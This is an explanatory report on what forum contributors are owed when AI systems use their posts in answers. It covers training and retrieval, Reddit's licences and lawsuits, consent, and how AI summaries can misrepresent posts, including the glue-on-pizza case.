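# What is owed to people whose forum posts become AI advice

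## How a forum post becomes part of an AI answer

On internet forums, people ask and answer questions in public, usually under an invented name, or handle. Over several decades, forums have accumulated advice on illness, debt, divorce and leaking taps, most of it from amateurs and some from professionals writing in their spare time. Reddit, one of the largest, consists of thousands of communities called subreddits, each with its own subject and rules. It held more than 27 billion posts and comments by the autumn of 2026, according to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026).

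AI systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini now answer many of the questions people ask on forums, drawing partly on what people wrote there. In this report, an AI answer is the text such a system composes, including the summaries that search engines show above their links. A contributor is anyone who wrote a post or comment that an AI answer draws on, whether under a real name, a handle or no name. Contributors wrote for the other people in the thread, and probably few of them expected software to use their words to advise strangers. Whether this wrongs them depends a good deal on what happens to a post on its way into an AI answer.

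### A thread about sleeping pills

In this invented example, someone on a health forum asks how to come off sleeping pills after several years. A woman replies that she stopped over eight months while her doctor gradually lowered the dose. She says she sleeps well now and warns others not to hurry. A man writes that he flushed his pills down the toilet and slept like a baby, which the regulars recognize as a joke. A pharmacist corrects him beneath his comment, explaining that stopping suddenly after long use can bring the insomnia back worse than before and, with some of these pills, can cause seizures.

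Two years later, a stranger asks an AI system about giving up sleeping pills. The system replies that forum users report good results from stopping, including some who stopped all at once.

Both halves of that sentence have a basis in the thread. The woman did report a good result, and the man did write that he had stopped at once. But the sentence leaves out the eight months, the doctor, the warning, the pharmacist's correction and any sign that the man was joking.

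### Training and retrieval

The thread could have reached the stranger by either of two routes. One is training. A language model, the program at the core of a system like ChatGPT, uses a very large set of numbers to predict the next word in a text (strictly, the next fragment of a word). Developers start with random numbers and an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The training procedure runs a passage through the model, compares each prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to give that word a higher probability. After training on trillions of words, the model can write fluently on almost anything. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its own answers, which makes it useful as an assistant.

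Developers get forum posts by copying public pages or through a data licence, a contract in which a platform lets an AI company use its users' posts, usually for money. The finished model keeps no record of who wrote what. The sleeping-pill thread would change the model's numbers very slightly, as would thousands of other threads about the same pills. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, mostly one that appeared many times in the training text, but an ordinary post leaves nothing that anyone could trace to its writer.

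The other route is retrieval, in which the system fetches existing pages or posts when a question is asked and gives them to the model as material for its answer. Chen and Koudas (2026) observed this process in *What Drives AI Citations?*. They sent 651 questions about home internet service in the United States to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days, then replayed the questions through the companies' programming interfaces, which expose the searches behind an answer. The model first rewrites the user's question into several search queries, and it writes new ones each time. A search engine ranks pages by how closely they match those queries in meaning. The model then composes its answer using the retrieved text and links to some of the pages, mostly those near the top of the ranking. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had just retrieved.

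Age does little to keep a post out of AI answers. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes an example in which ChatGPT searched one subreddit with a time window of 3,650 days, about ten years, and took six of the answer's eight citations from it. A contributor may have forgotten a comment years before an AI system fetches it.

AI models answer many questions without searching the web. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) gave 1,000 questions from advice and support forums to two OpenAI models that had the option to search. GPT-5, a model from 2025, searched for 20% of the questions, and the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6%. When the models didn't search, anything they drew from forums came from their training. Newer models may well search more often.

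A single answer can also draw on more than one of these routes. In Chen and Koudas's collection, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of internet providers had no support in any page it cited; those names came from the model. The links under an AI answer therefore don't list everyone whose writing went into it.

### Quotation, attributed summary and absorption

What a reader sees of the contributor depends on how the answer uses the post. A quotation shows the contributor's own words, often with a handle and a link to the thread, but leaves out the surrounding discussion. Someone who reads the man's line about flushing his pills as a quotation won't know that the forum's regulars understood it as a joke, and won't see the pharmacist's post below it.

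An attributed summary paraphrases what people posted and credits it to "some users" or a community. The sentence about good results from stopping is an example. The stranger can tell that the advice comes from people on a forum, but not that "forum users" are two people, or that one of them would object to being counted with the other. The answer may still link to the thread for anyone who wants to check.

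AI answers lose almost all of the personal voice of the forum comments they draw on. Goyal and colleagues compared comments that Reddit's own AI search feature had quoted with the answers it built from them. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments and 0.06% of the answers. The OpenAI models in the same test, when made to search, also used far fewer of these words than the forum comments did, so the loss seems to come with machine summaries in general. This matters for advice because rewriting "I stopped over eight months" as "stopping gradually works" turns one person's experience into a general claim, for which a reader would reasonably want different evidence.

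Absorption is the use of posts in training, after which they shape answers without being named or traceable. If the sleeping-pill thread had been used only in training, the model might tell the stranger that many people stop successfully, without mentioning a forum. The woman's post would have only a faint influence on the wording or content, mixed with that of countless others. Neither she nor the stranger could tell from the answer that her post had been used. She also could not claim that a sentence distorted what she wrote, since nobody presented it as hers.

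### Products that turn posts into advice

Reddit launched its AI search feature, Reddit Answers, in December 2024, at first for a limited number of users in the United States (Android Authority, *Reddit Answers is Reddit's answer to Google AI Overviews*, 2024). When a user types a question, the feature retrieves posts and comments from across the site and returns a text in sections, with quotations and a panel listing the source threads. Each quotation names the subreddit and links to the comment, and the text between quotations is attributed summary. In its *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Reddit describes the results as "curated, community-powered insights" and reports that over 75 million people search on the site each week, a figure that covers every kind of search, not only Reddit Answers.

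Goyal and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of how Reddit Answers selects comments. They took 10,000 questions from posts in twenty advice and support communities, put each to Reddit Answers three times, and collected the full threads behind the answers, 14.68 million comments in all. They then compared the comments it used with those it left out from the same thread. Votes mattered most. The typical selected comment had a higher score than 91% of its thread, while the typical unselected comment had a higher score than 45%. Selected comments also came early, and 92% of them replied directly to the opening post, compared with 53% of all comments. Formal language was associated with higher odds of selection, and personal storytelling with lower odds.

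These are correlations, but they suggest how Reddit Answers might treat the sleeping-pill thread. The man's joke replies directly to the opening question and could easily get the most votes. The pharmacist's correction sits one level down, which makes it less likely to be included, although its formal tone would help. The woman's comment is a personal story, which the feature tends to leave out. The result also depends partly on chance. When the researchers repeated a question a few hours later, Reddit Answers retrieved exactly the same set of posts in 42% of comparisons for the larger communities and 25% for the smaller ones, and when the posts differed, the text nearly always did too.

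Reddit Answers has given some dangerous advice about drugs, and Google also drew on forum posts for a health feature, "What People Suggest", which it unveiled in March 2025. Android Authority's *Google is finally killing its search tool* explains that the feature used AI to sort what people had written online about living with a given condition into short summaries, so that patients did not have to read through the forums. At the launch, Google spoke of "the potential of AI to transform health outcomes across the globe", according to KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers*, which takes the quotation from The Guardian. The Guardian reported the feature's removal on 16 March 2026. Critics had objected that the material came from forum conversations and social posts rather than medical professionals, but Google said it removed the feature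 to simplify the results page and not because of quality or safety, according to eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026). Android Authority found that explanation too convenient because Google had withdrawn its AI summaries for questions about liver tests a few months earlier, though this timing is only suggestive and does not establish Google's motive.

Seven weeks later, on 6 May, Google announced another way of bringing forum posts into its AI answers. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Google vice president Budaraju (2026) wrote that the answers would include previews from public discussions, social media and other first-hand sources, together with a creator's name, a handle or the name of the community. In one example, a person who wants to photograph the northern lights sees quotes from a photography forum about exposure time,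 with links to the full conversation. Because the previews quote posts, they keep more of the contributor's own words than "What People Suggest", which summarised them.

Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice* describes a sample image from Google in which the heading "Expert Advice" appeared above quotations from forums, WordPress blogs and Reddit. Google has since said that the heading varies, and MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* gives "Community Perspectives" as an alternative. "Expert Advice" may suit an experienced amateur photographer, but in the sleeping-pill thread it would suit only the pharmacist. The woman described her own case and never claimed to be an expert, and the heading would be plainly false above the man's joke, even if he were quoted exactly.

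### How often AI answers cite forums

Forums' share of the pages that AI systems cite varies with the product and the question. In one of the more recent counts, Chen and Koudas found that Reddit alone accounted for 13% of the pages Gemini cited on home internet between late June and late September 2026. Given the same questions, ChatGPT took 64% of its citations from the internet providers' own websites. People choosing a provider like to hear from other customers, so 13% is probably high for Gemini's answers in general.

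*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined a broader set of 11,000 real search queries. It found that social media and forums together received 8.5% of the citations in Google's AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of its results page), compared with 0.1% for GPT-4o-mini with web search.

The shares can also change within days. In data from the monitoring company Promptwatch, reported in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from 3.83% in late July and early August 2026 to 0.52% in mid-August. Reddit's citations in AI Overviews fell by only 11% over the same period. Promptwatch did not know the cause and could not rule out a fault in its data collection.

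All of these numbers count links, so they don't measure what a system learned from forums in training. A system may have learned a great deal from forums even if it never cites one.

A link also brings the contributor few readers. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits. Nearly everyone else saw only the answer's version of a post. Fischer reports that people who follow a link from a search engine to Reddit will still be able to read the post there, even as the company moves most of its site behind a login.

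### Harm and wrong

If the stranger with the sleeping pills is hurt, whether the answer harmed the people involved, including the contributors, is a separate question from whether it wronged them. Harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as health, money or reputation, whether or not anyone did wrong. A wrong is a breach of something owed to a particular person, who can then complain of it even if it did them no harm. A theft both harms and wrongs its victim, which may be why everyday speech seldom separates the two.

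A person can be harmed without being wronged. A woman opens a bakery across the street from an older one. Her bread is better, so customers switch, and within a year the other baker has to close. Losing his living is a serious harm, but she competed honestly and took nothing that she owed him, so his loss is bad luck and gives him no complaint against her.

A wrong can also occur without harm. A man keeps his neighbour's spare key for emergencies. While she is on holiday he lets himself in, reads her letters, puts each one back in its place and never tells a soul. She is no poorer and no less well regarded, and she never finds out. He has still wronged her, and if she did learn of it she would not need to show any damage before she could object. (One might reply that he set back her interest in privacy, and so harmed her after all. But if "interest" stretches to cover whatever a person is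 owed, every wrong becomes a harm by definition, and the word "harm" no longer tells us anything about how her life has gone.)

Suppose the stranger reads the AI answer, throws the pills away and ends up in hospital. The stranger is harmed, but the woman who warned against hurrying has lost no money, and her reputation is untouched because the answer names nobody. The company behind the system has wronged her only if it owed her something about the use of her words, and the stranger's injury does not by itself prove that it did. Suppose instead that the stranger sees a doctor first, cuts down slowly and does well. The answer has then harmed no one, but if the woman was owed a fair report of what she wrote, she still did not get it.

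## Consent and what a platform licence covers

Platforms can argue that the woman who wrote about her sleeping pills accepted the site's terms when she joined, that those terms let the site license her posts, and that an AI company with a licence therefore owes her nothing more. Much of this is probably correct as a statement of the law. Whether it also answers her moral complaint depends on what kind of agreement she gave and what it covers.

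### Legal permission and valid consent

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. People normally own the copyright in the posts they write, so a forum needs a licence even to display them. Courts in the United States usually enforce a site's terms against users who never read them, as long as the site gave fair notice and the user clicked a button or did something else that counts as accepting. A forum with millions of members could hardly operate without this rule, but it also means that people can give legal permission without having read the terms that grant it.

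Consent in the moral sense turns an act that would wrong someone into one that doesn't. For example, a dentist who drills a patient's tooth is assaulting him unless he has agreed to it. Most accounts of consent set four conditions. The patient must be informed, meaning he knows roughly what the dentist will do. His consent must be specific, so agreeing to a filling doesn't cover an extraction. It must be free, so he can refuse without losing something he is entitled to. It must also be revocable, so the dentist has to stop if he raises his hand, although the drilling already done can't be undone. European data protection law sets much the same conditions when a company relies on consent to use personal data, but it also accepts other grounds.

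Legal permission can exist even when these conditions are not met. Suppose a tenant signs a forty-page lease, and one line lets the landlord photograph the flat for advertisements. A year later he arrives with a camera while she is in bed with flu. The lease may well protect him in court, but it would be odd for him to tell her that she had agreed to this.

### What Reddit's users agree to

People who post on Reddit keep ownership of their posts and give the company a licence to use them. In its *Complaint* (2025) against the data-scraping company SerpApi, Reddit says this licence is subject to its Privacy Policy and Public Content Policy, which the user agreement incorporates. The licence is non-exclusive, so the woman could also give the same text to a magazine or to an AI company of her choosing.

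Reddit's licence to use people's posts was broad long before AI answers existed. More than ten years ago, The Mary Sue's *Reddit Updates User Agreement, Can Now Use Your Content* quoted the clause then in force, which gave Reddit a "royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, unrestricted, worldwide license". This meant that Reddit owed the writer no payment, the licence had no end date, and the writer could not cancel it. The clause let Reddit reproduce and display posts and "prepare derivative works", which are new works based on an old one, such as a translation or an abridgement. The Mary Sue warned its readers at the time that the licence included commercial use.

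Reddit gives developers who use its data interface a more limited licence. Reddit can revoke it, and developers may not train AI models on the content without a separate agreement.

Reddit explained what its users' licence meant for AI only after the first big sale. It announced its deal with Google on 22 February 2024. In a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that month, it told investors that users' posts were valuable for training language models and that it would keep selling them for that purpose, according to 404 Media's *Reddit: 'We Are in the Early Stages of Monetizing Our User Base'*. On 9 May, eleven weeks after announcing the Google deal, Reddit published its Public Content Policy, which tells users how it licenses what they write. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company set out rules partly because people had come to believe licensees could do anything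 they liked with the material, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

### What the AI companies receive

Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, and OpenAI made a similar agreement in May 2024, according to Courthouse News' *Reddit sues AI startup claiming chatbot trained on stolen data* (2025). Google gets automated access to posts for use in its products, which can mean training, retrieval or both. Contributors are not parties to either contract, and most of what they can know about the terms comes from Reddit's own descriptions.

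Those descriptions contain real protections. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reports that licensees may not use deleted posts, pass material to law enforcement or infringe intellectual property rights, and that nobody may send users advertisements without their consent. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* adds bans on background checks, facial recognition and government surveillance, and a promise that Reddit will never license private messages. These protections guard privacy or property, but none concerns whether an AI answer reports a post accurately, which the woman with the sleeping pills would care about most.

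A contract between Reddit and Google also cannot widen the contributor's consent. If she consented only to having strangers read her post, Reddit had no wider consent to sell. The price Google paid is not evidence of whether she consented to more.

### Deleting a post

Deleting a post is the closest a contributor can come to withdrawing consent. PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training* explains that Reddit's licensees must connect to its Compliance API, which automatically notifies them when a user deletes a post or comment. A company that copies the site without a licence gets no such notice. Users would not know whom to ask to delete their posts either, because they "have no way of knowing which parties have scraped and obtained their data", as Reddit put it in its suit against Anthropic, quoted in The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for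 scraping site content to train Claude*.

The system could work well for retrieval. Once the licensee has the notice, it can stop giving the post to its model, and the next answer will not use it. Training is harder to address. Pixel Envy's *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* welcomed the rule but doubted that it could apply to posts a model had already learned from, since developers will not retrain a model every time someone deletes a comment. Removing one post's influence from a finished model is a separate technical problem. Until developers can do it, telling users that licensees respect deletion will mislead those who think this covers the model as well as the stored copy.

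The woman can't delete her story to keep it out of AI answers without also taking it away from the people on the forum, including someone who might have tapered slowly because of it. She can therefore revoke her consent only by undoing the good she meant to do. If she has forgotten her password or the comment itself, she can't withdraw anything.

### Stack Overflow's licence and the 2024 protest

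Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, works under different terms. Its contributors publish under a licence from Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard permissions for sharing work. Anyone may copy and adapt an answer, even commercially, but must credit the author, link to the licence and indicate any changes. People who publish an adaptation must put it under the same licence and may not suggest that the author endorses them or the adaptation.

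These conditions would address two problems with AI advice. With a note of changes, a reader would know that "stopping gradually works" is somebody else's rewording. The rule on endorsement would stop a company from presenting a contributor as endorsing an answer built from her post. But the conditions bind only those who need the licence. Copyright protects an answer's wording but not its facts or methods, so a company whose system restates a programming trick in new words may owe no credit under the licence. Stack Overflow's terms also give the company a separate, permanent right to exploit contributions commercially, so it can make deals without relying on the Creative Commons licence.

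On 6 May 2024, Stack Overflow and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would use the site's content to improve its models and would show it in ChatGPT with attribution. Some contributors tried to delete their best answers in protest or replaced them with statements against the deal. Moderators restored the answers and suspended accounts. One user reported that moderators reversed his edits within an hour and suspended him for seven days.

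The protesters had a weak legal case because both permissions are irrevocable. Their moral case was mixed. Someone who publishes under a licence that lets anyone use the work commercially has little ground to object when a particular company makes money from it. And when others have corrected and linked to an answer over ten years, they have a stake in it too, so Stack Overflow had a decent reason to keep it readable. The protesters had a better case about credit. They had given their work away on condition that people credited them, and training a model on an answer credits nobody. They had reason to doubt that attribution in some ChatGPT answers would meet that condition.

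### Control over how posts appear

On 29 October 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that its commercial deals let the company decide which uses of its data are allowed and "how it's presented". *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years of open browsing* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the remark from Huffman's post announcing that Reddit would become mainly a site for people with accounts. His reasons were a better experience for users, the advertising business, safety regulation and protecting Reddit's data. He wrote that most scraping happens through the pages that anyone can open without an account. Reddit had already begun to require a login for its older interface for the same reason, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Require You To Log In To Use Old Reddit*. It planned to test the wider change first outside the United States.

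The login wall affects many readers, since 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors in the second quarter of 2026 were not logged in. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, who studies online communities and takes part in one of Reddit's history forums, expects the wall to discourage people from contributing, according to Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026). The wall also changes the terms for people who have already contributed, because they wrote when anyone could read the whole thread. If fewer outsiders can read threads while licensed AI companies keep their access, more of them will know a thread only through an AI answer, and the way that answer presents it will matter more.

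Huffman's remark matters because Reddit has contracts with Google and OpenAI, but contributors don't, and so have no means of asking either company for anything. Reddit's position resembles that of a publisher who sells the translation rights to a cookery book and keeps the right to approve the translation. If the translator changes "never eat these beans raw" to a suggestion to serve them raw, and the publisher hasn't checked, the author could fairly blame the publisher as well as the translator, even if her own contract never mentioned translations. The publisher took money for her words and was the only one on her side of the deal who could have stopped the mistake.

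By the same reasoning, Reddit owes it to its contributors to make some use of the power it says it has. It could require licensees to keep warnings with the advice they qualify, publish its terms on presentation, and give contributors a way to report distortions and get them corrected. It cannot check every AI answer, or reasonably be asked to guarantee them all. The contracts may regulate only logos and links. If so, Reddit's duty is smaller, but it should also claim less for the contracts. Reddit has no such excuse for Reddit Answers, because it designs that product itself.

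### Reddit's lawsuits against AI companies and scrapers

Reddit made its users' rights part of its case when it sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in San Francisco on 4 June 2025. *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes Reddit's allegation that Anthropic trained on users' personal data "without ever requesting their consent". Advice was part of Reddit's appeal as training data. A 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers, which Reddit cites, listed relationship advice and gardening among the subjects of the subreddits with the best training text. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had blocked its crawler from Reddit since May. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots accessed the site, or tried to, more than 100,000 times in the following months.

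Reddit bases the suit on its user agreement and several claims under California law, not on copyright infringement. One of those claims is interference with its contracts with users. Reddit has promised users certain privacy protections, such as honouring their deletions, and it argues that a company that copies posts without a licence prevents it from keeping those promises.

Anthropic disputes the claims. It moved the case to federal court, arguing that the dispute was essentially about copying and that federal copyright law therefore overrode the state claims. In 2023 it had told the US Copyright Office that training is lawful because it copies text only to analyse it statistically. Judge Trina Thompson rejected the argument for federal jurisdiction and returned the case to state court on 30 March 2026. Her order refers to "privacy covenants owed to users", according to Rijo's *Anthropic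 loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) interprets the order as treating the interference claim as Reddit's attempt to vindicate its users' privacy rights. The order decided only which court would hear the case. Anthropic's lawyer called Reddit's contract theory "an allegation of a bargain". By late September 2026, the company had not yet had to answer the allegations on their merits.

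In the other suit, filed in New York in October 2025, Reddit sued SerpApi, two more data-scraping companies and Perplexity, which runs an AI answer service. According to Reddit, the scrapers disguised their software as ordinary visitors to collect posts from Google's results pages, and opened about three billion such pages in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit alleges that Perplexity used posts obtained this way. It is suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical barriers around copyrighted works.

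SerpApi (2026) replied that Reddit has no standing to sue over posts that its users wrote. In a statement printed by The Salem News, the company accused Reddit of selling the posts without users' knowledge or consent, and said, "But Reddit doesn't own it. The people who wrote it own it." In *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, the technology writer Masnick makes the same point about ownership and sees such lawsuits as an attempt to charge for access to the open web. The defendants also argued that a barrier that lets any human reader through does not control access.

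On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* sets out his reasons. Reddit owns tens of thousands of posts that it wrote itself. It had plausibly lost profits, because Perplexity did not need to buy a licence while SerpApi supplied the posts. Getting round the deletion feature could also damage Reddit's reputation, since being able to delete posts helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility. He dismissed one of the anti-circumvention claims, along with the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims, which he held that copyright law overrides. Judge Thompson had let claims with the same names stand against Anthropic. Google had sued SerpApi on similar grounds and lost at this stage, because it had not plausibly shown that its barrier operated with the copyright owners' authority, according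 to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. Reddit could point to the rights its users had granted, so a contributor who accepted the terms years ago helped to authorise a barrier she had probably never heard of.

The New York case has not reached trial. The latest reported development came in November 2026, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

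Reddit is the plaintiff in both cases and would receive any damages. Against Anthropic, it seeks lost licensing revenue, among other things. Law360's *The Future Of Gen AI Training Amid Reddit Data Scraping Suit* (2025) notes that Reddit has also offered to license the defendants in New York if they pay and accept its guardrails. If Reddit wins, the same companies might therefore still use the same posts, but pay Reddit and follow better rules on deletion. Neither case raises the question of credit and payment, including whether contributors deserve a share. No one in this dispute asked the contributors for consent. SerpApi is right that they own their posts, but it collected them without asking. Reddit relies on a clause in its terms for its own sales, even though it accuses Anthropic of never requesting consent.

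### The argument that contributors agreed

Set out in full, the platforms' short answer has four premises:

1. Contributors accepted the user agreement.
2. The agreement lets the platform license their posts to AI companies.
3. Composing an AI answer from a post is a use that the licence covers.
4. Using someone's words in a way she has agreed to does not wrong her.

An AI answer composed under a licence therefore wrongs no contributor. The argument does not apply to companies that scrape without a licence, though they may have other defences.

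Contributors legally accepted the agreement. Most of them surely didn't read it, but accepting terms unread plausibly still commits a person to what she could expect such terms to contain. A railway passenger who hasn't read the conditions of carriage can't complain when the guard enforces a smoking ban, but she could complain if the conditions gave the railway her suitcase. Reddit's users could expect a licence to display their posts beside advertisements. Since the spring of 2024, anyone who followed the news could also expect sales to AI companies. Most contributors were also free to refuse, since nobody has to give advice on Reddit, although someone with a rare illness may find that the only other people who have it talk there.

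The claim that the licence covers AI answers confuses copying a post with restating it. Permission to prepare derivative works allows a company to shorten or reword the text, but a company that tells others what somebody wrote must also report it honestly. Suppose a newspaper prints readers' letters on condition that it may cut them. A reader writes that the new bridge is not safe, and the editor cuts the word "not". She can still complain that he made her say the opposite, because her permission to shorten the letter did not release him from reporting her honestly.

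An attributed summary may not need copyright permission. Anyone may tell a friend that some people on a forum came off their pills slowly and slept well, whether or not Reddit has licensed the thread. The teller has a duty to report this accurately, and a licence to copy neither creates nor removes that duty. The premise that agreed uses wrong nobody also overlooks the duty to take care. A patient who agrees to a filling can still complain if the dentist carelessly fills the wrong tooth.

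### Consent given before AI answers existed

Nobody could have told a woman who posted in 2013 and left the site a year later about AI answers, because there were none. The platforms' best argument is that she gave open-ended permission and accepted the risk of unexpected uses, as people sometimes do knowingly. Suppose a man gives his late father's letters to a library "for any purpose", and twenty years later a novelist uses them to create an unpleasant character. He may hate the book, but he chose those words and can't accuse the library of exceeding them.

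The son thought about the letters before deciding to let them go, whereas the forum user wanted to answer a stranger's question and agreed to "unrestricted" use by posting her reply. She is unlikely to have weighed up unknown future uses, so her consent should extend only to the kinds of use she could have had in mind. A phone app that shows the thread puts her post to the same use through new technology, as does a search preview that links to it. A book of the forum's best comments would have surprised her as a commercial use, but she could have understood it. An answer that replaces the thread, and advises someone who never sees her warning, is further from what she could have had in mind. Her permission might cover a faithful quotation in such an answer, but it is a weak basis for a summary that describes her experience in general terms.

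The absorption of a post into a model is a harder case. The poster didn't foresee it either, but her post leaves only a faint trace, and the resulting answers attribute nothing to her. People who regard training as a use of her work will think she should have been asked, while those who compare it to a person learning from many books will think there was no need to ask. The consent she gave when she posted can't settle this disagreement, which is about whether training requires consent at all.

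What contributors do later can provide some evidence of consent. Someone who knew about the AI deals and kept posting in 2026 has agreed to much more than someone who left in 2014, at least for the new posts. Silence about old posts is weaker evidence, especially from people who never heard about the deals.

### The best reply for the platforms

A platform could drop the argument from consent and say that most of what happens never needed it. People who publish advice accept that others will repeat it, summarise it and build on it. A librarian who reads the sleeping-pill thread can tell a caller what is in it without tracking down the woman to ask. If contributors could veto every restatement, a forum would be useless to the strangers it exists to help. On this view the licence benefits contributors, because it brings notice of deletions and a ban on surveillance, which none of them could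 have negotiated alone and which scrapers don't offer.

This reply defeats the broad complaint that AI companies may never use a post without asking its writer. But it is awkward for Reddit, which is suing companies for using public posts without permission. Reddit can answer that the scrapers, unlike a librarian, disguised themselves as millions of visitors to open three billion pages. That is a fair objection to how they collected the posts, but not to telling people what is in a thread obtained honestly.

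Anyone who is compared to the librarian should also be held to her duties. If the librarian told the caller that people on the forum had stopped all at once with good results, but left out the joke, the doctor and the pharmacist, the woman could object to that account of the thread, even though she had no right to prevent an accurate one.

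## Misrepresentation: when an answer distorts what someone wrote

To misrepresent someone is to give others a false idea of what that person said, meant or stands for. A librarian who describes the sleeping-pill thread but leaves out the doctor and the warning misrepresents the woman who wrote about them. Misrepresentation requires an attribution, because a sentence can't give a false idea of someone it doesn't refer to. The attribution doesn't have to include a name. "Some users" is enough, and a link after a sentence is a weak attribution, since readers will assume the linked page supports the sentence. Misrepresentation can happen without bad intent, and even when every word is true.

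An answer can be wrong about the world without misrepresenting anyone. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which examines how language models summarise documents, instructs graders to count a summary as faithful if it keeps the meaning and strength of the document's main claim, even when that claim is false. If the woman had also written that coffee never keeps anybody awake, an answer that reported this as her opinion would repeat a mistake but represent her correctly. If the system instead replied that a forum user advises against coffee in the evening, it would misrepresent her, even though the advice is better.

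Plagiarism is passing off someone else's words or ideas as your own. It hides who said something, but it doesn't have to distort what they said, since a plagiarist may copy them perfectly.

A fair paraphrase changes the wording, and usually shortens it, but leaves the reader with the right idea. For example, "One user tapered off over eight months with her doctor's help" is a fair summary of a longer post. One way to test a paraphrase is to imagine a reader who opens the thread after reading the answer. If the thread surprises him on a point that matters to his question, the paraphrase wasn't fair. The contributor's approval is a poorer test, because some people object to any summary and others enjoy a flattering one.

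### How an answer can distort a post

An answer can often distort a post just by leaving out a qualification. "A forum user stopped taking sleeping pills and now sleeps well" contains nothing false, but many readers will assume she simply stopped. The woman mentioned the eight months and the doctor because they were part of what had worked.

A joke can become advice because the signs that it is a joke often lie outside the text, as with the man's comment about flushing his pills. Likewise, if someone in the thread asks, "Could I just skip every other night?", a summary may list skipping nights among the users' suggestions. Professional comedy can also be taken literally. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an evaluation by public broadcasters, describes how Gemini, when asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, cited a satirical Radio France segment as if it were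 news and altered a line from it.

Quoting someone out of context means repeating their exact words without the surrounding material that fixed their meaning. On a forum, that material includes the question they were answering. The pharmacist's warning about seizures was meant for people who had taken the pills for a long time. If a traveller who took them for three nights asks about stopping and receives the same warning, the pharmacist seems alarmist, even though the words are his own. Reddit Answers regularly moves posts to new questions in this way. Goyal and colleagues found that fewer than a fifth of the posts it retrieved came from the community where the question had first been asked. In a subsample of 589 questions, 79% had no retrieved post that matched the question more closely than the original post did. Many contributors' words are therefore used to answer a question only roughly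 like the one they had in mind.

The system can also merge several people's accounts into one. "Users stopped over anything from one night to eight months and slept well" gives the woman and the man a shared view that neither holds. A typical text from Reddit Answers draws on about seven communities and seldom includes unpopular opinions, so a reader may think people agreed when they had argued. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of those Goyal and colleagues collected but only 0.53% of those Reddit Answers selected.

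Old posts can mislead readers when an answer presents them as current. Microsoft's Copilot answered a question about bird flu with the claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Similarly, the woman wrote that she slept well "now", but two years later she may be back on the pills. Adding the date of her post would solve this.

Naming the wrong author matters most to people with a professional reputation. If a pharmacist corrects a forum post that recommends flushing pills, and an answer credits that recommendation to "a pharmacist on the forum", it gives him the opinion he was correcting. ChatGPT made this sort of mistake when it attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, to President Zelensky, even though the article it cited named her.

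### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google made AI Overviews available to all its users in the United States. By the end of the month, one of these summaries had become the best-known example of a forum joke turned into advice. In *The Reason That Google's AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza*, Landymore describes a screenshot in which the answer to the search "cheese not sticking to pizza" suggested mixing some cheese into the sauce and then adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue".

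People online traced the glue tip to an 11-year-old Reddit comment by a user called Fucksmith, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*. He had recommended glue to someone whose cheese kept sliding off, and promised that it would also add a unique flavour. His comment had eight upvotes, and the top comment in the thread was "Too much sauce, bro".

BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* mentions an AI answer that said geologists recommended eating one rock a day. Some of the odd answers seemed to come from Reddit comments or The Onion, a satirical site. Google told reporters that such answers were "isolated examples".

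Landymore blamed the training of models on text scraped from the internet, but Google's explanation points to retrieval. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the affair, Google wrote that the feature shows only information backed by top search results, and that it goes wrong for reasons such as "misinterpreting a nuance of language on the web". It admitted that some answers had featured "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". On this account, the system found a real comment and repeated the tip closely enough, but failed to recognize it as a joke. Google then limited the use of satire, and the use of forum posts and other user-written material in answers that could mislead people.

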